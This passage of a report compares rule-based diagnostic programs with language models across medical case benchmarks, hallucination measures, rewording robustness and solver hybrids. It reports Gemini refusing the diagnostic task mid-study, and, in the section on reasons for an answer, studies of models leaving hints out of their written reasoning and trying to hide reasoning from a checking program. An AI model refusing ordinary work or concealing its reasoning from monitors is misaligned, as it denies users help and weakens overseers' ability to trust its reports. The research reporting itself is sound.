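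DXplain cannot read a written case, so people had to prepare its input. Three physicians, from a group of six outside the DXplain team, marked the findings in each case, and the researchers kept any finding that at least two had marked. Two of DXplain's developers, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated these findings into the program's vocabulary. The researchers gave the language models the case text and asked them to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and rank at least 25 diagnoses. Halfway through the cases, Gemini began refusing, replying that it was only a language model, and the researchers had to reword the request. A system succeeded on a case if the correct diagnosis was among its first 25.

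| Cases with the correct diagnosis (of 36) | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings only | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Listed, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In first five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| In first five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

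DXplain led on the number of diagnoses listed, but none of its leads was statistically significant. Its leads without laboratory results came closest to significance (*p* = 0.09 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against Gemini). With 36 cases, the study could detect only a very large difference. The hospital group's press release was nevertheless titled *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*.

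The DXplain columns bear on Hubert Dreyfus's argument that people pick out what matters before a rule-based program starts work. The physicians often disagreed about which findings were relevant, and about half of the findings marked as relevant were marked by only one physician. DXplain did no worse without this selection, and slightly better when laboratory results were included. But people still had to turn each case history into a list of findings for DXplain, a step the language models did not need.

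### DXplain's misses

DXplain failed to list the diagnosis in nine cases, whichever version of the input it received. Since its knowledge base covered every disease, it must have failed at ranking, as QMR usually did with the hospital patients in Calgary. Several of the nine patients had a rare disease but only vague findings such as fever, chills and anaemia. When many diseases fit equally well, DXplain puts the common ones first. This is sensible for most patients, and favouring rare diseases would produce more false alarms.

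Other misses came from errors in the knowledge base. The profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had. DXplain scored aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, too low when symptoms had lasted a long time, and this patient had had chest pain for three weeks. An editor can find and correct such entries, though XCON's early history suggests that correcting a few known errors does little to prevent new ones. In another case, the evidence was misleading. The patient had bleeding around the brain but no classic signs of it, the illness had lasted unusually long, and a head scan had shown no bleeding.

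The systems often missed different cases. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis with at least one version of the input in 27 of the 36 cases, GPT-4 in 24 and Gemini in 22. DXplain found seven of the 12 diagnoses that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 found four of the nine that DXplain missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Together the three systems found 33 of the 36 diagnoses, which is why Feldman and colleagues suggest combining them. Part of that gain comes from having more guesses, since a physician who used all three would have up to 75 suggestions to read.

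A language model's score can also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rutledge, in which GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis among its first six in 61% of the same 36 cases. They consider this consistent with their own 64%, but their figure counts the first 25 diagnoses. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis among its first five in only 36% of their cases. One extra diagnosis is unlikely to explain the gap between 36% and 61%, so the prompt, the scoring or the model version probably mattered more than the choice between GPT-4 and DXplain. Nobody appears to have repeated the DXplain comparison with a language model from 2025 or 2026.

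### Isabel and the rheumatology cases

Isabel Pro, a commercial program, ranks diseases by how often the patient's symptoms appear with them in a collection of medical texts. It has no hand-written rules, but specialists curate the collection. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared it with ChatGPT-4 on 201 cases, made up of the same 36 cases and another 165 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

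ChatGPT-4 ranked diagnoses slightly better than Isabel, placing the correct one in its first ten in 68.7% of cases against 65.0%. Isabel's longer lists contained the correct diagnosis more often, in 175 cases against 164. The researchers then gave ChatGPT-4 Isabel's list, told it to imagine two experts discussing the case, and asked it to reorder the list without adding anything. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the first ten rose to 72.0%, and the number with it anywhere in the list rose to 186. Reordering alone could not have raised that number above Isabel's 175, so either ChatGPT-4 added diagnoses despite the instruction or the paper describes the run wrongly.

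Isabel gives the same answer every time, whereas ChatGPT-4's answers varied. Across five identical runs, its overall score stayed between 69% and 72%, but the correct diagnosis kept its original rank in only about 40% of cases, and in some it moved by almost 50 places. Of the 201 references ChatGPT-4 supplied, one for each correct diagnosis, 70 were accurate, 91 had errors and 40 did not exist.

In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) tested the three systems on 60 short cases that gave only the patient's age, sex and symptoms. ChatGPT-5 Thinking named the exact diagnosis first in 26.7% of cases and among its first five in 58.3%. OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, medical products that combine a language model with a search of medical sources, named it first in 35.0% and 23.3% of cases, respectively.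 In an earlier study of the same cases, three traditional programs, Isabel, Ada and Symptoma, all scored lower on first choices.

ChatGPT-5 Thinking did not beat the older ChatGPT-4o, which had named the exact diagnosis first in 40.0% of these cases, eight more than the newer model. The two were almost level when their first five diagnoses were counted. Kremer and colleagues link this to earlier reports that ChatGPT's performance can decline over time. The difference could also be due to chance, since they ran each case once.

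### Exomiser and rare genetic diseases

A traditional program outperforms language models most clearly in diagnosing rare genetic diseases. Exomiser compares a patient's findings, written in a standard vocabulary, with profiles of known diseases, much as INTERNIST-1 did. It normally also uses the patient's DNA sequence, and with that data it ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients in a British genome project. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) withheld the DNA data and gave Exomiser and seven language models the findings from 5,213 published cases.

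| Correct diagnosis | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| Among first three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| Among first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

With thousands of cases, chance cannot explain this gap. A computer marked the answers by matching each one to a catalogue of diseases, so no judge had to decide whether a vague answer was close enough. Memory does not explain the gap either, because the cases were public and seeing them in training would have helped a model.

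However, the input format suited Exomiser. The language models received lists of standard terms instead of a physician's account, which often no longer existed in usable form. Some of the authors had also helped to develop Exomiser, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. A likely reason for the result is that little has been written about most of the more than 10,000 rare diseases. Language models learn most about the subjects people write about most, whereas a curated profile gives a disease with twenty known patients the same standing as a common one.

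Researchers have since narrowed this gap by giving a language model tools. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, DeepRare uses DeepSeek-V3 to coordinate more than 40 specialised tools. The patient organisation Global Genes reports that DeepRare matched or beat the leading diagnostic software. This result does not show how well DeepSeek-V3 would do without the tools.

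### The Massachusetts General Hospital case records

Language models have improved quickly on published case records from the series that the Pittsburgh group used to test INTERNIST-1. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested two early models on 75 cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on all 143 diagnostic cases from 2021 to September 2024. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested several later models on 377 cases and cited an earlier result for 20 internists who could search online.

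| | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 20% | 24% (first three) |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 22% | 42% (first three) |
| o1-preview | 143 | 52% | 78.3% (whole list) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 377 | not given | 69% (first ten) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 377 | not given | 78% (first ten) |
| o3 | 377 | 60% | 84% (first ten) |
| 20 internists with online search | 302 | 24% | 45% (first ten) |

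All these models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. The internists are also a lower standard than the experts the hospital invites to discuss the cases. In the INTERNIST-1 test, those experts found 81% of the major diagnoses.

To check whether o1-preview's training data included the published answers, Brodeur and colleagues compared its results on cases published before and after its training cutoff. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only about 34 later cases, so a modest effect of memorization remains possible.

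The marking was generous in that two physicians gave a list full marks if it contained the exact diagnosis anywhere. In one case, a skin infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, the model received full marks after putting anthrax first and the right infection third.

Brodeur and colleagues also include a chart that compares diagnostic programs from 2012 onwards with language models, and they interpret it as showing continued improvement over earlier generations. The scores come from separate publications, and the preprint of their study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), states that the systems were not all tested on the same cases. The chart is therefore evidence of a general trend, but the gap between two bars does not measure how much better one system is than another. The published version of the study dropped "superhuman"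 from the title.

QMR's 93% on 27 case records is higher than any score in the table, but the operator had entered the final test results. Language models also score higher when they have more information. When Buckley and colleagues revealed each case one event at a time, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event and about 55% after the fifth. Case records are also unusually tidy because physicians have already collected the facts and edited them for teaching. When o3 received the images and tables without the narrative, it listed the correct diagnosis among its first ten in 40% of cases.

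In the revised version of *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley and colleagues tested their program CaBot on harder cases, using the referral letters of 72 patients whose doctors had failed to find a diagnosis. CaBot combines a language model, in this test GPT-5.4, with a search of 1.6 million medical journal abstracts. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). However, the reference answer for 46 of the 72 patients was only the specialists' leading hypothesis. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named it in eight (31%).

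### Six cases from 1994

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on six cases from Berner and colleagues' 1994 study of diagnostic programs, using the versions Goh and colleagues had edited for their trial. The model's median score was 97%. It earned points on each case for three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, so the score is not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. Because of this scoring and the editing, the figure is not directly comparable with the older programs' results.

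The results for physicians come from earlier studies of the same cases. The table also includes a second set of five cases about how to manage a patient.

| Median score | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with their usual references | 74% | 34% |

On the diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over the unaided physicians just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and its small lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. On the management cases, its lead was large and significant. News reports and commentators often repeated those scores, 89% for o1-preview and 34% for the unaided physicians.

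allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post that also became a letter to *Science*, objected that the management scoring favoured long answers. One question about weight loss had 22 items that could each earn points, with no deduction for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earned the same single point as asking whether the patient could afford food. In another experiment, for a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still marked the plan as helpful.

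This is a strong objection to the size of the 55-point gap. Physicians who had to justify every test to a patient or an insurer would have reason to list fewer. The objection does less to explain why o1-preview scored twice as high as GPT-4, unless o1-preview's answers were also much longer.

Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median score on the diagnostic cases by only two points, although the model alone scored far above them. In the 1999 study, physicians who consulted QMR or Iliad put the correct diagnosis on about 6% more of their lists. In both studies, physicians would have gained much more by accepting the program's good suggestions. Buckley and colleagues think physicians might gain more if they could follow a program's argument as well as its conclusion, as they would with a colleague. In their blinded test, five internists compared CaBot's written discussions of case records with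 those of the invited experts. The internists guessed the author correctly in 16 of 62 attempts and rated CaBot's text higher.

### Estimating probabilities

Expert systems took most of their numbers from specialists, and the Leeds group had found in the 1970s that clinicians' estimates were worse than measured frequencies. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's probability estimates with those 553 practitioners had given in an earlier study. Each case described a patient and then gave a test result, and the reference ranges came from the medical literature. These are the preprint's median estimates after a positive test.

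| Probability of disease after a positive test | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

For breast cancer, both models' estimates were close to the published figures, while the practitioners' were far too high. Breast screening is a common textbook example of how a positive test can mislead, so it probably appeared often in the models' training data. For urinary infection, the reference range stays below 9% even after a positive test, and the models and practitioners were all far off. The models may have learned this error from physicians' writing. A knowledge engineer who interviewed the same practitioners would have entered similar errors into a rule base,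 where they would have been visible.

### Emergency-room patients

Most of these tests used selected and edited cases. Brodeur and colleagues also took a random sample of patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency room and used their unedited records. They gave o1 (the full release of o1-preview) and two experienced internists the records of 76 patients as they stood at three points. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians established the final diagnosis from the complete record, then marked the lists without knowing who had produced them. When asked to guess the source, they usually said they could not tell.

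| Exact or very close diagnosis listed | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, after the nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Long answers cannot explain o1's lead here, because everyone was limited to five diagnoses. The lead was largest on arrival, when there was least information, and o1 was right about nine more patients than the better internist. On admission the difference was two patients, which is well within chance. allenlimd's letter makes the same point and calls this the study's best experiment. The marking was partly subjective, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

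The arrival notes included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the doctors' assessment and plan. The Calgary researchers had removed such conclusions before they tested QMR. The internists read the same notes as o1, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores for the later stages partly reflect the reasoning of the doctors who had examined the patients.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, who found that language models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing possible diagnoses. This is compatible with the emergency-room result, because the Harvard study compared the models' performance on two tasks, whereas the emergency-room experiment compared a model with physicians on one. A model can do worse with early, incomplete information and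 still beat physicians, who also do worse with it.

Reports that o1 outperformed doctors in emergency-room decisions overstated the evidence. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave second opinions and did not manage patients in real time. The experiment did not test the main decisions emergency staff make, which are who needs help first, whom to admit and what to do immediately.

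## How rule-based systems and language models fail

On the 36 unpublished cases, DXplain and GPT-4 listed fairly similar numbers of correct diagnoses but often missed the diagnosis in different cases. A score counts these misses but doesn't distinguish mistakes a user would notice from those that look like good advice, or show whether anyone could correct the cause.

### Questions outside a program's scope

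MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when a user entered a bacterium it did not list. This was a safer failure than its incomplete advice on cholera, which looked like any other consultation.

King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AI has long had difficulty deciding which knowledge a case needs. King argues that scientific problems suit AI because each needs mainly its own narrow context. DENDRAL could infer a molecule's structure without knowing anything about the chemist who made it, but almost any fact can matter in a patient's case. Cyc's builders hoped to supply this wider context by hand.

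A language model has no list of permitted subjects, so it can produce an answer to almost any question, including one on which its training text held little. In that case it may decline to answer or produce a plausible guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do each, using 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

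The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

In late 2026 the leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score overall, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

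The rates are easier to judge next to the number of right answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and some figures in this table are calculated from it.

| Of every 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
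| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 4.5 | about 37.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gets 21 more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about seven or eight more wrong. Fable 5.2 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might well be true for a physician looking up a dose.

A low rate does not by itself mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also depends on the settings; Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high. All these models learn by predicting text, so the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that frequent guessing comes largely from how developers train and configure a model. It also suggests that developers could reduce guessing, though the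 models might then give fewer right answers.

### The claim that expert systems did not hallucinate

Defenders of rule-based AI sometimes say that expert systems did not hallucinate when the question stayed within their field. This is true in one sense, because an inference engine can combine only the rules and facts it holds, so MYCIN could not have made up a journal article. ChatGPT-4 made up 40 of the 201 references it supplied in the comparison with Isabel.

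Expert systems gave many false answers even on cases within their field. The Pittsburgh group tested INTERNIST-1 only on cases whose diagnoses were in its knowledge base, and five of its 22 definitive diagnoses were wrong. The soybean rules that Michalski's group wrote from plant pathologists' descriptions put the wrong disease first in 26.1% of 340 cases, all within the rules' field, and gave no diagnosis in 2.1%. Counting only the first choice, their rough hallucination rate, the share of failures in which they gave a wrong diagnosis instead of none, was 93% (26.1/28.2).

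That figure is harsh, because the program printed a ranked list and the right disease was usually on it. Counting any list that included the right disease as correct lowers the rate to about a third. Answering trivia questions and diagnosing diseased leaves are also very different tasks. Still, the calculation shows that when these rules failed to produce the right answer, they usually produced a wrong one instead of none.

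Users also often cannot tell whether the condition holds. In the Calgary study, one patient in nine had a disease missing from QMR's knowledge base.

When an expert system gave a wrong answer, a person could in principle find the cause, such as a false rule, a missing rule or a wrong entry by the user.

### Reworded questions

Expert systems rarely had trouble with wording, because people translated each case into the program's vocabulary. The risk was that the person entering the case would misread it.

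Language models work from the problem as written, and researchers have tested whether small changes to it affect their performance. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Scores generally fell on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. The original questions were public, so some models may have seen them in training.

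In a second experiment, the problems included a remark that had no bearing on the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, as did a small open model. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem usually did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from their training text instead of reasoning logically.

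The first experiment was weaker evidence than it seemed. A model that fails one version of a question will probably fail others, so fifty versions are not fifty independent tests. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for this when they retested 20 of the models, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 study had aimed to keep them similar. The size of the numbers explained half of the remaining cases. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with irrelevant remarks, so their criticism does not apply to the kiwi result.

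Later models cope much better with distracting remarks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original questions and changed them in seven ways, at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the questions contained distracting material. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports English accuracy of 99.0% on original questions and 97.4% on generated ones in one comparison, and 96.0% and 95.4% in another. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

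The evidence on harder problems is less clear. *Magenta* (2026) reworded every problem in that year's AIME, a 30-problem American competition for strong school mathematicians, without changing any answer. The accuracy of one open model fell from 90% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and that of a much smaller one fell from 80% to 70%, a loss of three. Typing errors can reduce accuracy more than rewording does. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school problems from 90% to 70%, even when the model wrote out its steps, though GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

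Having a computer do the arithmetic does not correct a model's misreading of the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested methods in which the model writes a program for each problem and a computer runs it. These methods had improved scores on fixed sets of questions but did not make models more consistent when the questions varied. If a model's program mistakenly subtracts the small kiwis, the computer will do the subtraction correctly and return a wrong answer. The grocer's engine fails in the same way when it applies a false rule to the Parmesan.

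### Easy questions, asked again and again

One trial per case is enough to test a rule-based program, but a language model needs repeated trials because its answers vary. In the Google study *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

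*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam of 544 questions in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and one of the other models in the study scored 18.6%.

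Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The figure still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task that nobody will check, because the questions are so easy that users would not think to check the answers.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to fail, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. But the models that took the exam were often newer than those five, which should have made it easier for them.

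The comparison with expert systems also needs care, because 73% of the wrong answers were to visual questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. With MYCIN, a person examined the stain under a microscope and typed in the result. When working from written facts, as both kinds of program do, the best models fail considerably less often than the overall figure suggests.

### Wrong knowledge and a changing world

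Correcting a disease profile in DXplain improves every later consultation that uses it, although in a large rule base such a correction may have side effects, as DEC's maintainers found with XCON. Errors are hard to notice, and one can remain in the knowledge base for years until a patient's case exposes it.

A language model has no entry to edit, so nobody could have directly corrected o1-preview's overestimate of the chance of a urinary infection. Developers can train the model further, or a user can put the right information into the prompt. The altered version of the SARA tax test gives some idea of how well a prompt works, because the models had to use its new figures instead of any from their training. GPT-5 and later models mostly followed the text they were given, but not reliably enough, so users would still need to check their answers.

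Both rule-based programs and language models can fail when the facts they rely on change. When Congress alters a tax rate, a rule-based program keeps applying the old one until somebody edits its rules. DEC was changing about half of XCON's rules every year to keep up with its products. A language model can also rely on old information, since its weights reflect text from before the end of its training, but it can use the new law when given the text. GPT-6 completed far more tax returns without error when it could search the web, although some of that gain may have come from finding instructions that had not changed.

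Neither rule-based systems nor language models signal when their knowledge is out of date. If the maintainers of a rule base record each rule's date and author, they can list the rules that a new statute affects. Developers can't make such a list for a language model's weights, and can only test the model with questions about the new law.

### Long chains of steps

An inference engine loses no accuracy over a long chain of rules if the rules are true and unqualified, but MYCIN's certainty factors shrank with each step. Suppose a physician enters a fact with complete certainty and each rule in a chain has a factor of 0.8. The certainty falls to 0.8⁷, or 0.21, after seven rules and to 0.17 after eight. That is below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so the ninth rule would not run. The program would then fail to reach the chain's final conclusion from that evidence, even if the conclusion was true.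 MYCIN's chains were short, so this rarely mattered.

Early language models failed with much shorter chains. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their school math problems one clause at a time. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. The next version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, to $0.30, so the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The last version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the total to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the drops grew larger.

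GSM-Symbolic found that models' accuracy fell faster with each clause added to a math word problem, and took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning formally. Compounding errors alone would not produce an accelerating fall. At 90% accuracy per step, a model gets one-step problems right 90% of the time, two-step problems 81% and three-step problems 73%, so each extra step lowers accuracy by slightly less than the one before. But a clause may add more than one step, and a discount that depends on the total is harder to work out than another price band. The accelerating fall could therefore mean only that the later clauses were harder.

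The models of 2025 and 2026 can sustain far longer chains of steps, such as GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps. When they fail, the output is usually complete and fluent but contains a wrong step. A program that stops for lack of certainty is easier to deal with, because the user can see that it has stopped.

### Reasons for an answer

A grocer who types HOW will see that Rule 2 rejected the Parmesan, and anyone who knows cheese will spot the fault at once.

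A rule trace is good for finding false rules but poor for finding gaps, because it records only what happened. If a missing rule causes the program to overlook the salmon, nothing about fish appears in the trace. If a new rule in XCON kept an older one from running, the older rule would not appear either.

A language model's explanation can describe a method the model did not use. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of that method but no description of the model's own computation.

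A reasoning model's written steps are better evidence, but they can leave out a decisive factor. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In most of these cases, the reasoning gave a plausible argument for the answer but no sign of what had prompted it.

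Hints are an unfavourable test for written reasoning, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without any intermediate steps. Later the same year, Google DeepMind researchers tested models on harder tasks that they could not complete without writing out their work. The models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a program that checked their reasoning, unless the researchers gave them substantial help. Together, the results indicate that written steps are fairly trustworthy when the model needs them to reach the answer, and much less so when it does not.

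Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. If models keep getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, as the OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues suggests, there will be fewer problems that they can solve only by writing out the steps. A rule trace does not lose its value in this way, because an inference engine can reach a conclusion only by running its rules.

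## Systems that join language models to rules and proof checkers, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have built hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems that join a language model to a solver, a proof checker or a set of rules, hoping that each part will make up for the other's weakness. A language model works from the problem as written, but its steps are not guaranteed to be correct, while an inference engine can apply a long chain of rules without error once someone has translated the problem into its notation.

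Researchers disagree about this approach. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that in 2025 the main American AI association surveyed its members on whether neural networks alone could match human intelligence. The vast majority answered no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, still thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake.

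### A model that translates and a solver that answers

In *Logic-LM* (2023), Pan, Albalak and colleagues used GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models to translate problems into a formal language, and a solver then worked out the answer. For example, a sentence about a complete circuit making its bulb glow becomes, roughly, Complete(circuit) ∧ Has(circuit, bulb) → Glowing(bulb). For simple if-then problems, the solver was Pyke, an expert system shell that chains forward and backward like the grocer's program. For harder logic and for ordering puzzles, they used a theorem prover and other solvers. If the solver could not run a translation, the system used the answer that the model reached by writing out its own steps.

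The table shows GPT-4's results. LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles about putting objects in order, and AR-LSAT consists of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

| | GPT-4 alone, writing out its steps (%) | GPT-4 with a solver (%) | Translations the solver could run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 80 |
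| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 33 |

Whether adding a solver helps depends largely on how accurately the model translates problems. If a model translates 80% of problems correctly and the solver never errs, the pair will be right about 80% of the time, or slightly more because a bad translation sometimes leads to the right answer by luck. The solver therefore helps a model that scores below 80% on its own and harms one that scores above it. GPT-4 hardly ever made a mistake on PrOntoQA unaided, so adding a perfect solver lowered its score by more than 15 points.

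A solver's accuracy does not fall as chains of rules get longer. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over unaided models grew from 7% on questions that needed no chaining to 39% on the longest chains. But language models have since become much better at long chains, so translation into the solver's language must now be more accurate for a solver to help. In 2026 tests, models joined to a solver averaged about 88% on FOLIO, so a solver would help there only if the model alone scored lower.

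Logic-LM also returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could correct its translation. On FOLIO this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 80% to 86%, but the accuracy of those that ran did not improve. An error message can identify a missing bracket but not a mistranslation such as "above" for "below", because the solver doesn't receive the English. *LOGIC-LM++* (2024), a successor designed to improve the correction step, reports that Logic-LM's formulas showed almost no improvement after several rounds.

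### Which problems suit a solver

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), He and Wang found that the benefit of symbolic solvers depends heavily on the problem. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between two of their tests is still instructive.

One test used Zebra puzzles, which give a list of clues and ask who lives in each house, which pet they own and so on. With six houses and six features there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements, and solving one requires trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. GPT-4o solved 9% of the hard puzzles alone, and 62% when it saw one worked example and wrote the clues as constraints for a solver. Even CodeLlama-13B, a small model, solved more puzzles overall with a solver than GPT-4o did without one.

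The other benchmark, EntailmentBank, tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from facts in everyday language. GPT-4o scored 82% alone and 27% when it translated the facts into Prolog. People leave out whatever their readers already know, and a solver can't use unstated facts. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had the same difficulty in *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025). They translated explicit logic well but did much worse on FOLIO and the law school puzzles, where the logic is often implicit.

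Contracts combine strict wording with unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. Each model first answered directly, then translated the clause and the statement into logic. Both a solver and the model then answered the same question using the translation.

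| Accuracy (%) | Model alone | Model judging its own formulas | Solver judging the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
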